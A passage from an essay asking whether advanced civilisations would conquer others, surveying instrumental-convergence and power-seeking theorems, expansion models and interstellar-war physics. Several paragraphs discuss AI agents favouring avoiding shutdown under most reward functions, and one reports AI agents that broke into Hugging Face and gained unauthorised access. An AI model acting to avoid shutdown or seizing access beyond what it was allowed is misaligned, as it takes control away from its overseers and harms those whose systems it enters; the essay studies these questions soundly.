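where sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if its utility there is the same whatever happens. It may still have a reason to act in the region, because what it takes may be useful elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns everything the agent puts into a region, plus something extra. Building solar panels can be a cheap lunch, since the panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If a region to which the agent is indifferent offers a cheap lunch, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere, then every optimal strategy involves taking resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, but could lose at most Δ in utility there, it still takes the resources whenever they would add more than Δ in utility elsewhere.

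They illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each of which is a 0, a 1 or a disordered X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and releases one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may value those in some regions more than those in others.

In one example, an agent's home is the four-bit region 0000 and its neighbour's is 1011. If the agent leaves its neighbour alone, the best it can do is burn two of its own bits and turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four of its neighbour's bits, it can fill its home with 1s and score 4. It will do this even if it gives its neighbour's 1s some weight, as long as that is less than half the weight it gives its own. At a weight between a half and one, it still burns two of the neighbour's bits. Above one, it burns some of its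 own bits to turn the neighbour's 0 into a 1, though the neighbour may have wanted the 0.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that in this universe the agent doesn't leave the region alone, whatever its values. Like Yudkowsky, they reply that the agent could take both Earth's resources and the richer sources elsewhere. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter holds roughly 100 million joules per square metre. Anyone who expects an indifferent agent to ignore this energy has to show that it isn't worth collecting.

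This is a good answer if the agent has capacity to spare. The theorems require that, because the plan for the neighbour's region may use only resources that the agent's other plans leave free. An expedition with one mining ship would do better to send it to an asteroid, as Dartnell argued, but a civilisation whose machines copy themselves could soon send ships to both the asteroid and the neighbour's region.

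Some of Omohundro's critics have argued that cooperation is a convergent instrumental goal, so intelligent systems would tend to become ethical. The agent in the model does cooperate, but it stops trading once it would gain more by force. Yudkowsky found the same limit in Ricardo's law.

The model's main weakness here is that it contains only one agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it can handle other agents only if the first can somehow predict the results of its actions in the regions they occupy. The model is therefore closer to mining than to war. If the inhabitants could make every attempt at theft use up more resources than it gained, the theorems would not apply.

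In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) has a different objection: it is unsurprising that an agent treats things badly when it cares nothing about them. He gives the example of coffee beans, which he cares little about and grinds every morning. For agents that do care, he thinks the result depends on how much weight they give to humanity's region. Human designers could easily make this weight large, and the agent would then bring resources into the region. Designers could also make the agent averse to risk, cap its utility, or forbid certain acts.

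Thorstad's reply is stronger for machines built by humans than for alien ones, because the designers of alien machines would have no reason to give humanity's region any weight. Some of his other remedies could still help, since a civilisation whose rules forbade taking what others hold could leave humanity alone without having heard of it.

### What random goals would favour

Several researchers have tried to measure how widespread the reason to seek power is by supposing that an agent's goals are random. For example, an agent might have to choose between a path that keeps outcomes A and B open and a path that leads only to C. If we know nothing about its preferences, we can treat all six rankings of the outcomes as equally likely. A or B comes first in four of them, so in two cases out of three the agent chooses the path that keeps two outcomes open. If the first path kept nine outcomes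 open and the other led only to a tenth, the agent would choose the first path in nine cases out of ten.

Even a modest price makes a large difference. Let the agent's utility for each of the three outcomes be a random number between 0 and 1, and suppose that keeping A and B open costs it c (between 0 and 1). The chance that it still prefers to do so is

2/3 − c + c³/3

which is 67% when c is zero, about 50% when c is 0.17 and only 21% when c is 0.5. The tendency to keep options open therefore tells us little about whether an agent would fight a costly war to do so.

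The best-known theorems of this kind come from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by the computer scientist Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and values later rewards less. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents it, the power of being in state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

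Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the most the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. Power therefore measures how well we should expect an agent in s to do when we don't know its goals.

Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a single state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move freely between two states can settle in the better one, so it has a power of 2/3, and with ten states its power is 10/11. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one position offers all the futures another does, after some of the states are relabelled, the first has at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, among all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states,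 at least as many favour the position with more options as favour the other.

Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Shutting down leaves it in a single state forever, while each room contains several states, so entering a room is better under most reward functions. They also conjecture that agents which care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their theorems do not establish this.

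In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) makes fewer assumptions about the agent's situation and goals. The agent maximises expected utility and goes through a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Tarsney draws the agent's utilities from a symmetric distribution, in which swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals. The distribution must also allow every set of goals and make it almost certain that the agent prefers some outcomes to others. He measures power by the range of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

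If one option offers every lottery that another does and some new ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever it wants, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to doing this, though he admits that this requires a lot of idealisation. Survival fits the argument better, because a living agent can usually do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened if it had died.

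Most real choices are harder to rank, because each option closes off something that the other leaves open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers the first option, which makes a good result certain instead of 92% likely. An agent that cares only about getting one particular outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. We cannot say which option offers more of the power that agents want unless we know which sort of agent is more common.

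This problem largely disappears if the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would be useful for almost any goal, and Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless seeking it has serious drawbacks or their prospects are already very good. Suppose that absolute power is worth 1 to an agent, a failed attempt 0, and its present situation u. The agent will make the attempt if its chance of success is greater than u. If u is 0.5, it needs a chance above 50%, but if u is 0.999, as it might be for an agent with satiable goals, it needs a chance above 99.9%. Tarsney thinks that in a world of many comparable powers, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what agents will do.

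This result applies better to a civilisation that could become a singleton by subduing every rival it might ever meet than to an old civilisation meeting a young one. The older civilisation might be able to gain complete control of the younger one's planet, but that is not absolute power in Tarsney's sense. If it already had a thousand stars, one more planet would hardly extend what it could do.

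### How much do the critics leave standing?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also studies agents with random desires, but he is more sceptical about what follows. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, he uses decision theory to work out which choices such agents would favour. According to Thorstad's summary of the results, the agents tend to keep their current goals, preserve their options and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow does not find a general tendency to seek power. He also warns that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, and the claim that agents have a reason to want it becomes true but uninteresting.

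These biases do not clearly favour conquest. Destroying a neighbour removes some options because it leaves fewer agents to interact with, as Gallow points out about humans and AI. A preference for leaving less to chance counts against starting a war whose outcome is uncertain. It could also favour removing an unpredictable neighbour, if the aggressor could do so without much risk.

Nathaniel Sharadin, another philosopher, questions what it means for an action to promote a goal. Instrumental convergence depends on this concept because it requires that some actions promote a wide range of goals. An action might promote a goal by making success more probable, or by fitting the goal in the right way. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the alarming conclusions people have drawn from instrumental convergence. The objection is fair against arguments that loosely treat resources as useful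 for everything, but it has less force in a specific case, such as an agent that wants more computation and could get it by enclosing a second star.

Thorstad gives the most detailed criticism in the 2026 paper. He separates three claims: that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the usual defences support the first two claims but not the third. As an example, he says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

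The informal argument for the catastrophic claim is that people will build AI systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that goals will go wrong to some degree, but points out that a system that cared slightly too much about green tea would also have the wrong goals. The argument works only if systems care so little about people, or so much about something else, that they would accept humanity's ruin. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the well-known example of a machine that gives everyone tumours in order to cure cancer quickly. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it rejected this plan and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that it understood the objection, but only weak evidence of how a far more capable system would act.

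The behaviour of AI agents in 2025 and 2026 does not settle whether agents without evolved drives would seek resources. Some, like those that broke into Hugging Face, gained unauthorised access, while many others completed their tasks without doing so. An agent that sought more resources might also have been imitating people, as with the self-preservation that Estep discusses.

Thorstad objects to Turner and colleagues' theorems partly because counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If machines behaved accordingly, people could make dangerous ones harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated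 machine would instead recognise that all these states are much the same, then the number of states is not a good reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

He also doubts that shuffled rewards tell us much about real agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have been one. He also wouldn't be more likely to turn to crime if more crimes were available. His values have causes, as would those of a machine that could learn about morality.

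This objection also applies to civilisations. Their goals would come from their evolution, their history and any changes they had made to themselves, and we have no reason to think those goals would resemble a random draw. We therefore cannot use the theorems to work out what fraction of civilisations would seek their neighbours' resources.

However, the no-other-reason premise is much stronger than anything these critics defend. It requires that no civilisation free from scarcity and evolved drives would ever have sufficient reason to conquer. Thorstad can refute the claim that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power without showing that none would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe an agent that would have sufficient reason to conquer. The critics give good grounds for doubting that such an agent is typical, but none of them shows that it is impossible.

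### From usefulness to conquest

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "resources are useful" and "an advanced civilisation will take ours" as nearly the same claim. To get from the first to the second, the argument must show that the civilisation would decide to acquire more than it has, to go beyond its own system to get it, and to take what others hold. The argument needs a further assumption for each of these decisions.

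A civilisation will seek more resources only if it would still benefit from them. It always would if its goal is insatiable, but if the goal can be satisfied, a rich civilisation would gain very little from having more. Acquiring the resources must also not conflict with something the civilisation values more, as robbing a bank would for Thorstad.

Expansion makes sense only if it benefits a civilisation more than making better use of local resources. Bostrom's self-replicating probe would take few resources to reach new systems, but expansion has other drawbacks. Bostrom lists reasons why a singleton might decline to develop a technology, including a final value that forbids it, a binding commitment, and the fear that the technology would threaten its internal stability. The same reasons could stop a civilisation from settling other stars. Colonies several light years away might diverge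 from the home system and become rivals, so a government that valued unity could prefer to have none.

Conquest requires still more, because the civilisation could choose to expand only into empty systems. One agent can gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and will not give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others cannot prevent it. Two civilisations that wanted the light of the same star for different projects would be in this position.

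Conquest also takes more resources when somebody resists. Self-Aware Systems (2009) describes competitors that each become so complex that the others must waste resources sensing and understanding them. This "Mutually Assured Distraction" drains all sides, so they have a reason to live in peace. It might even protect the weak from the strong, because setting a hard problem appears to take much less effort than solving one. The defence would work best for a mind whose secrets the attacker wanted, but it would do little for the inhabitants of a planet wanted for its iron, because the attacker could melt the planet down without understanding them.

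A stronger party that refuses to use force won't conquer a weaker one, even if it would gain more resources than it used. This constraint differs from the limited concern in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, which is outweighed once the gain elsewhere is large enough. An agent with an insatiable goal can still be a safe neighbour if it will not take what others hold, whatever the gain. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it. But we do know that a civilisation's members must have cooperated on a very large scale, and that most human societies have rules against theft and murder, although they have often failed to apply those rules to outsiders. The constraint would also have to cover the sunlight that reaches an inhabited planet, or it would not stop a builder from blocking that light.

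If civilisations had a 50% chance of making each of these three decisions after making the one before, half would seek more resources than they had, a quarter would expand and an eighth would conquer. These figures are only illustrative, but conquest must be rarer than expansion if some expanding civilisations refuse to use force.

Instrumental reasoning can also help preserve a constraint against force. A civilisation that values leaving others alone has the same reason to protect that value from change as the pi-calculating machine has to protect its goal of calculating pi. Bostrom observes that an agent might even make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that partners would trust it with deals they would otherwise refuse. This gives agents without evolved morality a reason to bind themselves, but only towards those whose cooperation is worth having. Such a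 promise would protect a young civilisation with nothing to offer only if it covered everyone.

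## Whether a few expanding civilisations are enough to defeat the prediction

Ćirković concluded in *Against the Empire* that the share of paths leading to galactic empires is very small or vanishing. A small share of a large number can still mean several empires. Suppose a million advanced civilisations arise, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of expanding without limit. On average, ten will, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000. If each expander also has a 1 in 10 chance of seizing inhabited systems, the chance of at least one conqueror is about 63%.

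Nobody knows the real figures, and humanity may be the only civilisation. But even if untypical civilisations are rare, that alone cannot make the generality premise true, because the premise covers every civilisation that matters. An untypical one could matter because it is close to Earth, or because it grows until it holds most of the available resources.

### The one per cent that keeps growing

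*Transcend Or Die*, an early reply to *Against the Empire* on the blog Overcoming Bias, accepts that some members of a species may lose their biological drives, but argues that they would only remove themselves from the competition: "Evolution is not a game you can win by forfeiting." If 99% of a species stopped expanding, the remaining 1% would regain the species' original numbers after 6.64 doublings.

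The arithmetic is right, since log₂ 100 = 6.64. After that many doublings, the two groups would be about equal in size. The post also predicts that those who stopped will shrink to a 1% minority, which would take 13.3 doublings. With growth of 2% a year, the groups would be about equal after about 230 years, and those who stopped would be a 1% minority after about 460.

These figures assume there are free resources for every doubling. Over interstellar distances, the speed of light prevents growth this fast, but a steady advance would also close the gap eventually. A civilisation that took a million years to settle a sphere of space would need another 3.6 million to settle one with a hundred times the volume.

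The calculation also assumes that the children of expansionists are expansionists. If 30% of each new generation gave up expansion, the number of expansionists would multiply by 1.4 instead of 2 in each doubling period, and the recovery would take nearly 14 periods. If half gave it up, their numbers would never recover. But some families would probably resist conversion better than others, and if they passed that resistance on, they would make up a growing share of the remaining expansionists.

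Finally, the calculation assumes that the majority does nothing. *Transcend Or Die* argues that the majority could stop expansionists only by changing their minds or killing them. It claims that either method would have to succeed completely, because any remaining expansionists would soon multiply. The majority would also need resources for the fight, and might have to expand to get them. The post concludes that a universe inhabited only by postbiological minds would need a law requiring every younger species to transcend or die. Civilisations that enforced such a law would be taking control of others' territory by force, so they would be conquerors themselves, even if their only aim was to prevent expansion.

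A majority that acts only once has to stop every expansionist, but one that keeps acting has to stop just over half of them in each doubling period. If it stopped 60%, for example, their numbers would be multiplied by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 each period, so they would shrink. This policing could work within a single planetary system, but it would be much harder against ships that had already left.

### Olson's rare expander

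In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), the physicist S. Jay Olson allows that most advanced civilisations may turn inward. He argues that these would occupy an insignificant fraction of the universe and would not hold back the few that expanded, which would end up with essentially all of the universe's resources. Like Bostrom, he thinks a single self-copying probe would be enough to start expanding.

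A civilisation might launch that probe because it had reached the limits of technology and could increase its abilities only by using more matter and energy. Olson adds that expansion could begin by accident, if somebody switched on a self-improving AI with a crude goal and inadequate safeguards.

To describe how such civilisations would fill space, Olson borrows the mathematics of phase transitions, in which bubbles appear at random places and grow until they merge, much as in boiling water. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, gives the fraction of the universe that they have not yet filled at time t as

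g(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′)

where f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilisations appear in each unit of volume, and V(t′, t) is the volume that a civilisation starting at t′ has filled by time t.

The formula can be used to work out how much the rarity of expanders matters. In a simplified universe that does not itself expand, with a constant rate f and a constant speed v, it becomes

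g(t) = exp(−π f v³ t⁴ / 3)

The time needed to fill a given fraction of space is then proportional to 1/f^(1/4). If 10,000 times fewer civilisations choose to expand, filling that fraction takes only ten times as long, because each one has more room to grow before it meets another. In the real universe, distant galaxies are moving out of reach, so expanders would never fill it if they were rare enough.

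Olson makes a similar argument about a civilisation that already occupies a galaxy. It would have around 10¹¹ planetary systems, and if the inhabitants of any one of them had even a mild preference for further expansion, they would send probes to other galaxies. If each system had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of launching probes, about 100 would do so. But the chances would not be independent if the systems shared an origin, a culture or a government. Whatever stopped one system from launching probes might stop the others too, in which case their number would make little difference.

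Ćirković has used much the same argument himself. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he warns that if humanity stayed on Earth, it would leave the resources of the cosmos to other species. Some of those species might also decide against expansion, but he sees no guarantee that all of them would. He argues that even if humanity were the first intelligent species in the Galaxy, the second, third or 275th would colonise it instead. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that the share of civilisations building empires may be vanishingly small. If he is right that some other species would colonise the Galaxy, a typical civilisation's preference for staying at home does not determine who ends up with it.

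But neither writer shows that the expander would conquer anyone. Ćirković imagines that humanity might survive in a kind of reserve, surrounded by friendly and considerate aliens who had settled everything else. And if the civilisations that stay at home occupy an insignificant fraction of the universe, an expander would give up only that fraction by leaving them alone. Olson's argument is therefore strong evidence against the generality premise as a claim about who will hold most resources, but the premise fails as a claim about conquest only if at least one expander is unwilling to give up that small fraction.

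### What a frontier selects for

Competition among the expanders could make them less willing to give anything up. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled a wave of colonists who spread by sending out "seeds". A seed is a self-contained ship that lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows a colony there and launches more seeds. The colonies differ in what they want and decide for themselves how to travel. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so each one goes to whoever lands first.

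In a simplified notation, the number of seeds from one colony that survive to reach the next destination is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the amount of resources the colony has when it launches, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Launching sooner leaves less time to grow, so R is smaller. Faster seeds may cost more, and longer flights kill more of them.

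Suppose G is greater than 1 at the front of the wave, so colonies there are multiplying. A colony could then launch a little earlier or fly a little further and still have more than one surviving descendant. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until G = 1, when there is no surplus left to exchange for speed. A colony at the front might then turn everything it can reach into a trillion seeds, of which one survives.

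The colonists would also devote substantial resources to protecting their seeds. If one seed in a trillion survives a flight, and the danger per light year is constant, a design that halves this danger raises the odds to one in a million. The design would be worth using even if each seed took up to a million times the resources to build. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who had inherited the preferences of those at the front but fallen behind would try to catch up rather than settle down and build lasting civilisations.

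If some colonists want to travel fast and others would rather stop and enjoy what they have, those who want to travel fast will be at the front. This doesn't require any of them to have a biological drive. Even if a species began its expansion with many different purposes, after enough generations its frontier would contain mainly colonists who cared about being there.

Hanson quotes the astronomer Michael Papagiannis, who in 1984 expected selection to have the opposite effect. Papagiannis argued that the vast distances between stars limit every civilisation's growth. Only those that replaced material growth with other goals would survive the resulting crisis, so the Galaxy would fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". This is plausible for civilisations that cannot leave home, but even a single one that can leave escapes the limit that was supposed to eliminate it.

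Hanson's result depends on many generations of colonists, whose values can change along the way. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that the many generations follow from assuming short journeys. If a civilisation instead launches probes directly at distant galaxies, it could cover the reachable universe in a few generations. Selection would then have little opportunity to change the colonists' aims, especially if they are digital and correct their copying errors.

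The long journeys might use surprisingly little of what the colonists reached. Sandberg considers a civilisation that can convert matter entirely into energy. If it turns a fraction f of its supplies into probes and uses the rest to accelerate them, they travel at

v = c √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. With f = 0.27, the speed is about 96% of c. At that speed, the mass of one solar system would be enough to send about 5 × 10¹⁴ kilograms of probes to every one of the 10¹⁵ stars in a supercluster of galaxies. Going faster brings diminishing returns, partly because collisions with dust and gas become more destructive. Sandberg therefore doubts that large-scale settlement has to waste a significant share of the universe's resources.

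He allows that Hanson's frontier would be more realistic if probes were so likely to fail that a civilisation had to send enormous numbers of them, or if competitors that had already reached the practical speed limit launched extra probes to improve their chances. Otherwise, the colonists at the front may be fast without having sacrificed everything else for speed.

### Could civilisations with other aims keep up?

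Even where speed decides who wins, an agent can adopt a winning strategy without adopting the values of those who invented it. A civilisation that wanted to fill the universe with music could first spread as fast as one that wanted only to spread, and start making music once there was nothing left to claim. Its probes would need instructions for that later stage, but these would add little mass to a machine that already had to carry the designs for an industrial civilisation. If the instructions slowed the probes by one part in a billion, the probes would be ten light years behind after ten billion light years, which is tiny compared with the distances between galaxies.

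Ćirković argues that a spaceship maximiser would defeat a paperclip maximiser. His argument does not depend on either mind having evolved drives, but it assumes that the paperclip maximiser would make paperclips while its rival built a fleet. A competent paperclip maximiser would build a fleet too, and make its paperclips after the danger had passed.

Sandberg's calculations suggest that a civilisation that used all its resources at once to leave quickly might lose a race to one that gathered more first. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away at 83% of the speed of light, and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival could reach only 55% of the speed of light by leaving immediately. It gathers resources from nearby stars instead, uses them to launch faster probes, and still arrives first, after 214 years. The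 richer group could have avoided losing by claiming the nearby stars as well.

Waiting to think might not be disastrous either. By Sandberg's formula, a civilisation racing across a billion light years at close to the speed of light could make up for a thousand years of deliberation by increasing its speed by about a millionth of the speed of light. This would not work if its rival was already travelling as fast as anyone can.

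The hardest competitors to imitate would be agents that valued growth for its own sake, which some writers on the long-term future call locusts. The musicians and the paperclip maximiser would both regret burning a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, so they could benefit from an agreement to slow down. A locust would have no reason to agree, because it wants to burn the galaxy. If the extra speed made a real difference, the musicians would have to burn their own galaxies too or fall behind. How much difference it would make depends on physics, and the diminishing returns in Sandberg's calculations are a reason for optimism.

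Some values also handicap a civilisation throughout the race, because it cannot postpone acting on them until the end. A civilisation might refuse to deceive its rivals, protect biological citizens who are easy to kill, or devote many resources to keeping distant colonies loyal to its ideals. Refusing to conquer is also a handicap of this kind, and its size depends on how common inhabited systems are. If one system in a million is inhabited, colonists who leave such systems alone have about a millionth less to grow with. Even after a thousand generations, with the loss compounding, they would be only about 0.1% less numerous than colonists who took everything. Selection this weak would matter little compared with differences in luck.

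Decency can also be an advantage in competition. Groups whose members cooperate often defeat groups whose members don't, which is probably one reason people value loyalty and fairness. Suppose two parties each gain 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, and a party that cheats a cooperating partner gains 5. If a cheated partner never cooperates again, the cheater gains an extra 2 today but loses 2 at every later meeting. Cooperating therefore does at least as well as cheating if the chance of meeting again is always at least one half.

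Competition does not always produce a single ruthless winner. Many species of plankton compete for light and nutrients in the same water. When one becomes very common, others can do well by exploiting or resisting it, which helps keep it from taking over. A population of machine minds could stay varied for similar reasons, and might invent something like law and reputation.

These mechanisms work best among parties of roughly equal strength that meet repeatedly, remember what happened and can punish cheats. Minds sharing one planetary system could easily satisfy those conditions. But two probes that pass each other at near light speed would probably never meet again, and a young civilisation could not punish an old one. Competition could therefore preserve kindness within an advanced civilisation without extending it to weaker outsiders.

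### One authority to stop the race

A singleton could prevent selection from starting by rationing reproduction, banning minds that valued only growth, and deciding whether anyone should leave the home system. A commenter on *Transcend Or Die* raised this objection and added that a singleton seems likely for reasons Bostrom has given. Hanson (2008) later wrote that whether humanity's descendants consume their surroundings as fast as possible or live sustainably will depend on how strongly they coordinate their behaviour during a crucial era. Living things have coordinated only locally, within a body or a tribe, which is why selection has had such power over them.

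The timing of the coordination matters because probes are hard to recall. If one leaves at 99% of the speed of light and the government changes its mind a year later, a radio signal takes 99 years to catch it. A police ship travelling at the same speed can't catch it while both are in flight. Sandberg notes that civilisations lose the ability to enforce coordination over large distances, so bad or missing rules could lead to major waste after the colonies had lost contact with one another. A singleton would have to settle the rules before the first probe left, and build them into the probes reliably enough to hold without supervision.

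The singleton would also have to refrain from expanding, since an authority that could stop everyone else from expanding could also organise its own expansion with no internal opposition. Even a peaceful singleton might have to be oppressive at home, because it could not let even one group of dissidents leave in a ship. Ćirković raises this problem in a footnote to *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, saying that all realistic singletons may turn out to be morally repugnant.

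The reply has a more basic weakness as a defence of the generality premise. Each singleton controls only its own civilisation. If a million civilisations arose independently, every one of them would have to establish an effective authority that chose peace. The first civilisation could instead police the others, but it would then be using force on younger civilisations that had never agreed to its rules. This might prevent other conquests, but it would hardly fulfil the prediction that advanced civilisations don't conquer.

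### When selection starts to favour conquest

In all three models of expansion, colonists compete mainly to arrive first. Hanson gives each oasis to the first seed that lands and ignores differences in the effort needed to defend it. Olson assumes that all expanders have reached the same technological limits, so none takes over what another has filled. Sandberg treats claimed resources as inviolable, reasoning that their owners could destroy them rather than surrender them. These simplifications are reasonable, but because of them the models predict fast settlers and provide very little evidence about whether those settlers would fight.

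Selection for speed may even work against conquest, because a colonist who stops to fight for an occupied system falls behind one who flies on to an empty one. The occupied system may still be in danger later. Hanson mentions that slower waves of colonists with different preferences could follow the first, using resources that grow too slowly to interest the leaders. A second wave at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half as much space in the same time. These later colonists might want a planet that the fastest ones had ignored.

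The incentives change more generally once expanding civilisations run into one another. Each can then gain territory only by persuading the other to give it up or by taking it. The frontier selected for fast colonists, but speed would no longer bring them new territory, and selection could begin to favour those who were better at seizing and holding occupied systems. Borders would stay where they formed if defenders could always hold out, but if defenders sometimes failed, small advantages could accumulate. A lineage that expanded its territory by a net 0.1% per generation would double its holdings in about 700 generations.

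## What conquest would cost across interstellar distances

Once expanding civilisations have filled the empty systems between them, their decision to seize each other's systems would depend partly on whether an attack could gain more resources than it used. One argument against interstellar conquest is that no attack could, even if the attacker were greedy and warlike.

Much depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount spent on defence. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* explains that mountains favour the defender and open country favours the attacker, and that new technology can shift the balance, as some think the machine gun did in the First World War. An attack pays only if

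p × G > C

where p is the chance of success, G is the value of what the attacker would gain, and C is the cost. It also has to pay better than the attacker's other options, such as settling an empty system.

### Ćirković's case against plunder

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković argued that interstellar expansion will always take a lot of resources unless physics allows shortcuts such as wormholes. War would increase the amount needed, because an arms race takes resources away from what a civilisation wants to do.

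Ćirković discusses war at more length in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. An invading force would be years or centuries away from its own factories, while the defenders would have theirs nearby. Ćirković thinks this would give the defenders an advantage of several orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate their forces. If the defenders were about to lose, they could destroy everything of value in the system except the star. An attacker that wanted the matter in stars could instead go to one of the billions that nobody defended.

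A threat to destroy everything in the Solar System except the Sun would deter an attacker that came for rare ores. But an attacker that wanted hydrogen or energy would lose very little, because the Sun contains more than 99.8% of the system's mass.

The undefended stars are a better reason for peace, while they last. Ćirković points out that billions of them would remain even if civilisations had colonised 99% of the Galaxy. If they were scattered at random, the nearest one would on average be only about 4.6 times (the cube root of 100) as far away as the nearest star of any kind, so a sensible raider would usually make the longer trip. Once none remained, he suggests, it might make more sense to go to another galaxy nearby. This is much harder to believe, because even the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small companion of the Milky Way, is about 160,000 light years away, while the nearest occupied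 star might be five. An attacker would go that far only if the defenders' advantage was enormous.

Some attackers would have motives other than plunder. Ćirković accepts that a fanatical movement might try to spread its creed by force whatever the odds, but he thinks this unlikely because radio signals could spread it at much lower cost. He observes that religions today rely on televangelists rather than crusades. But signals would be no use to a movement that wanted its neighbours dead, and if it wanted this badly enough, G could be larger than any realistic cost. The cost argument therefore assumes a limit to how strong motives are, though it needs no claim about where they come from.

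### Lasers and moving targets

In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge imagines a war between two Type III civilisations in neighbouring galaxies, such as the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light years apart. Both have developed every useful technology that known physics allows, and neither can travel or signal faster than light. Millidge concludes that a defender who had prepared for war would have a large advantage.

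The fastest weapon would be a laser. Wiblin suggests that collectors around a great many stars, firing together, could deliver 10³⁵ watts to a single planet in the other galaxy. That is the output of about 260 million Suns. Pulling Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 2 × 10³² joules, so the beam would do it in

2 × 10³² joules / 10³⁵ watts = 0.002 seconds

or two milliseconds. Wiblin says a few microseconds, but the slip makes no difference to his argument. The victims would have no warning, because no signal could outrun the beam.

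The calculation assumes that the whole beam lands on the planet. In practice every beam spreads, and at a distance L the radius of the lit spot is at least about

r = 1.22 λL / D

where λ is the wavelength of the light and D is the width of the emitter. An online review of Millidge's physics, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, makes this its main objection. It attributes to Millidge the claim that an emitter 1,000 km wide could focus nearly all its power on a spot a few hundred kilometres across. For infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, the formula gives a spot with a radius of 29 million km, about a fifth of Earth's distance from the Sun.

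The objection is right, but the review overstates the necessary width, giving 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres when the formula gives about 10¹¹ metres for a spot with a radius of 300 km. That is about two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun, and a civilisation that encloses stars might manage it. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) also rules out beams between galaxies, but its estimate of the spread from a one-kilometre emitter is a thousand times what its own formula gives.

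Earth would catch only about one part in 20 million of the light from the 1,000 km emitter's badly focused beam, but even that light would be nearly 30 billion times as intense as sunlight and would deliver enough energy to pull the planet apart in about half a day. A jet from a galaxy's central black hole would be a much weaker weapon. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* calculates that a jet one degree wide would be about 44,000 light years across by the time it arrived from Andromeda, and some 19 million times fainter than sunlight.

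A bigger problem for the attacker is that the target may have moved. An observer in Andromeda sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and a beam takes another 2.5 million years to reach it. Stars and planets follow such predictable paths that the attacker could still hit them. But if a space habitat changed its speed by one metre per second just after the light left it, it would be about 160 billion km from its expected position when the beam arrived, more than 1,000 times Earth's distance from the Sun.

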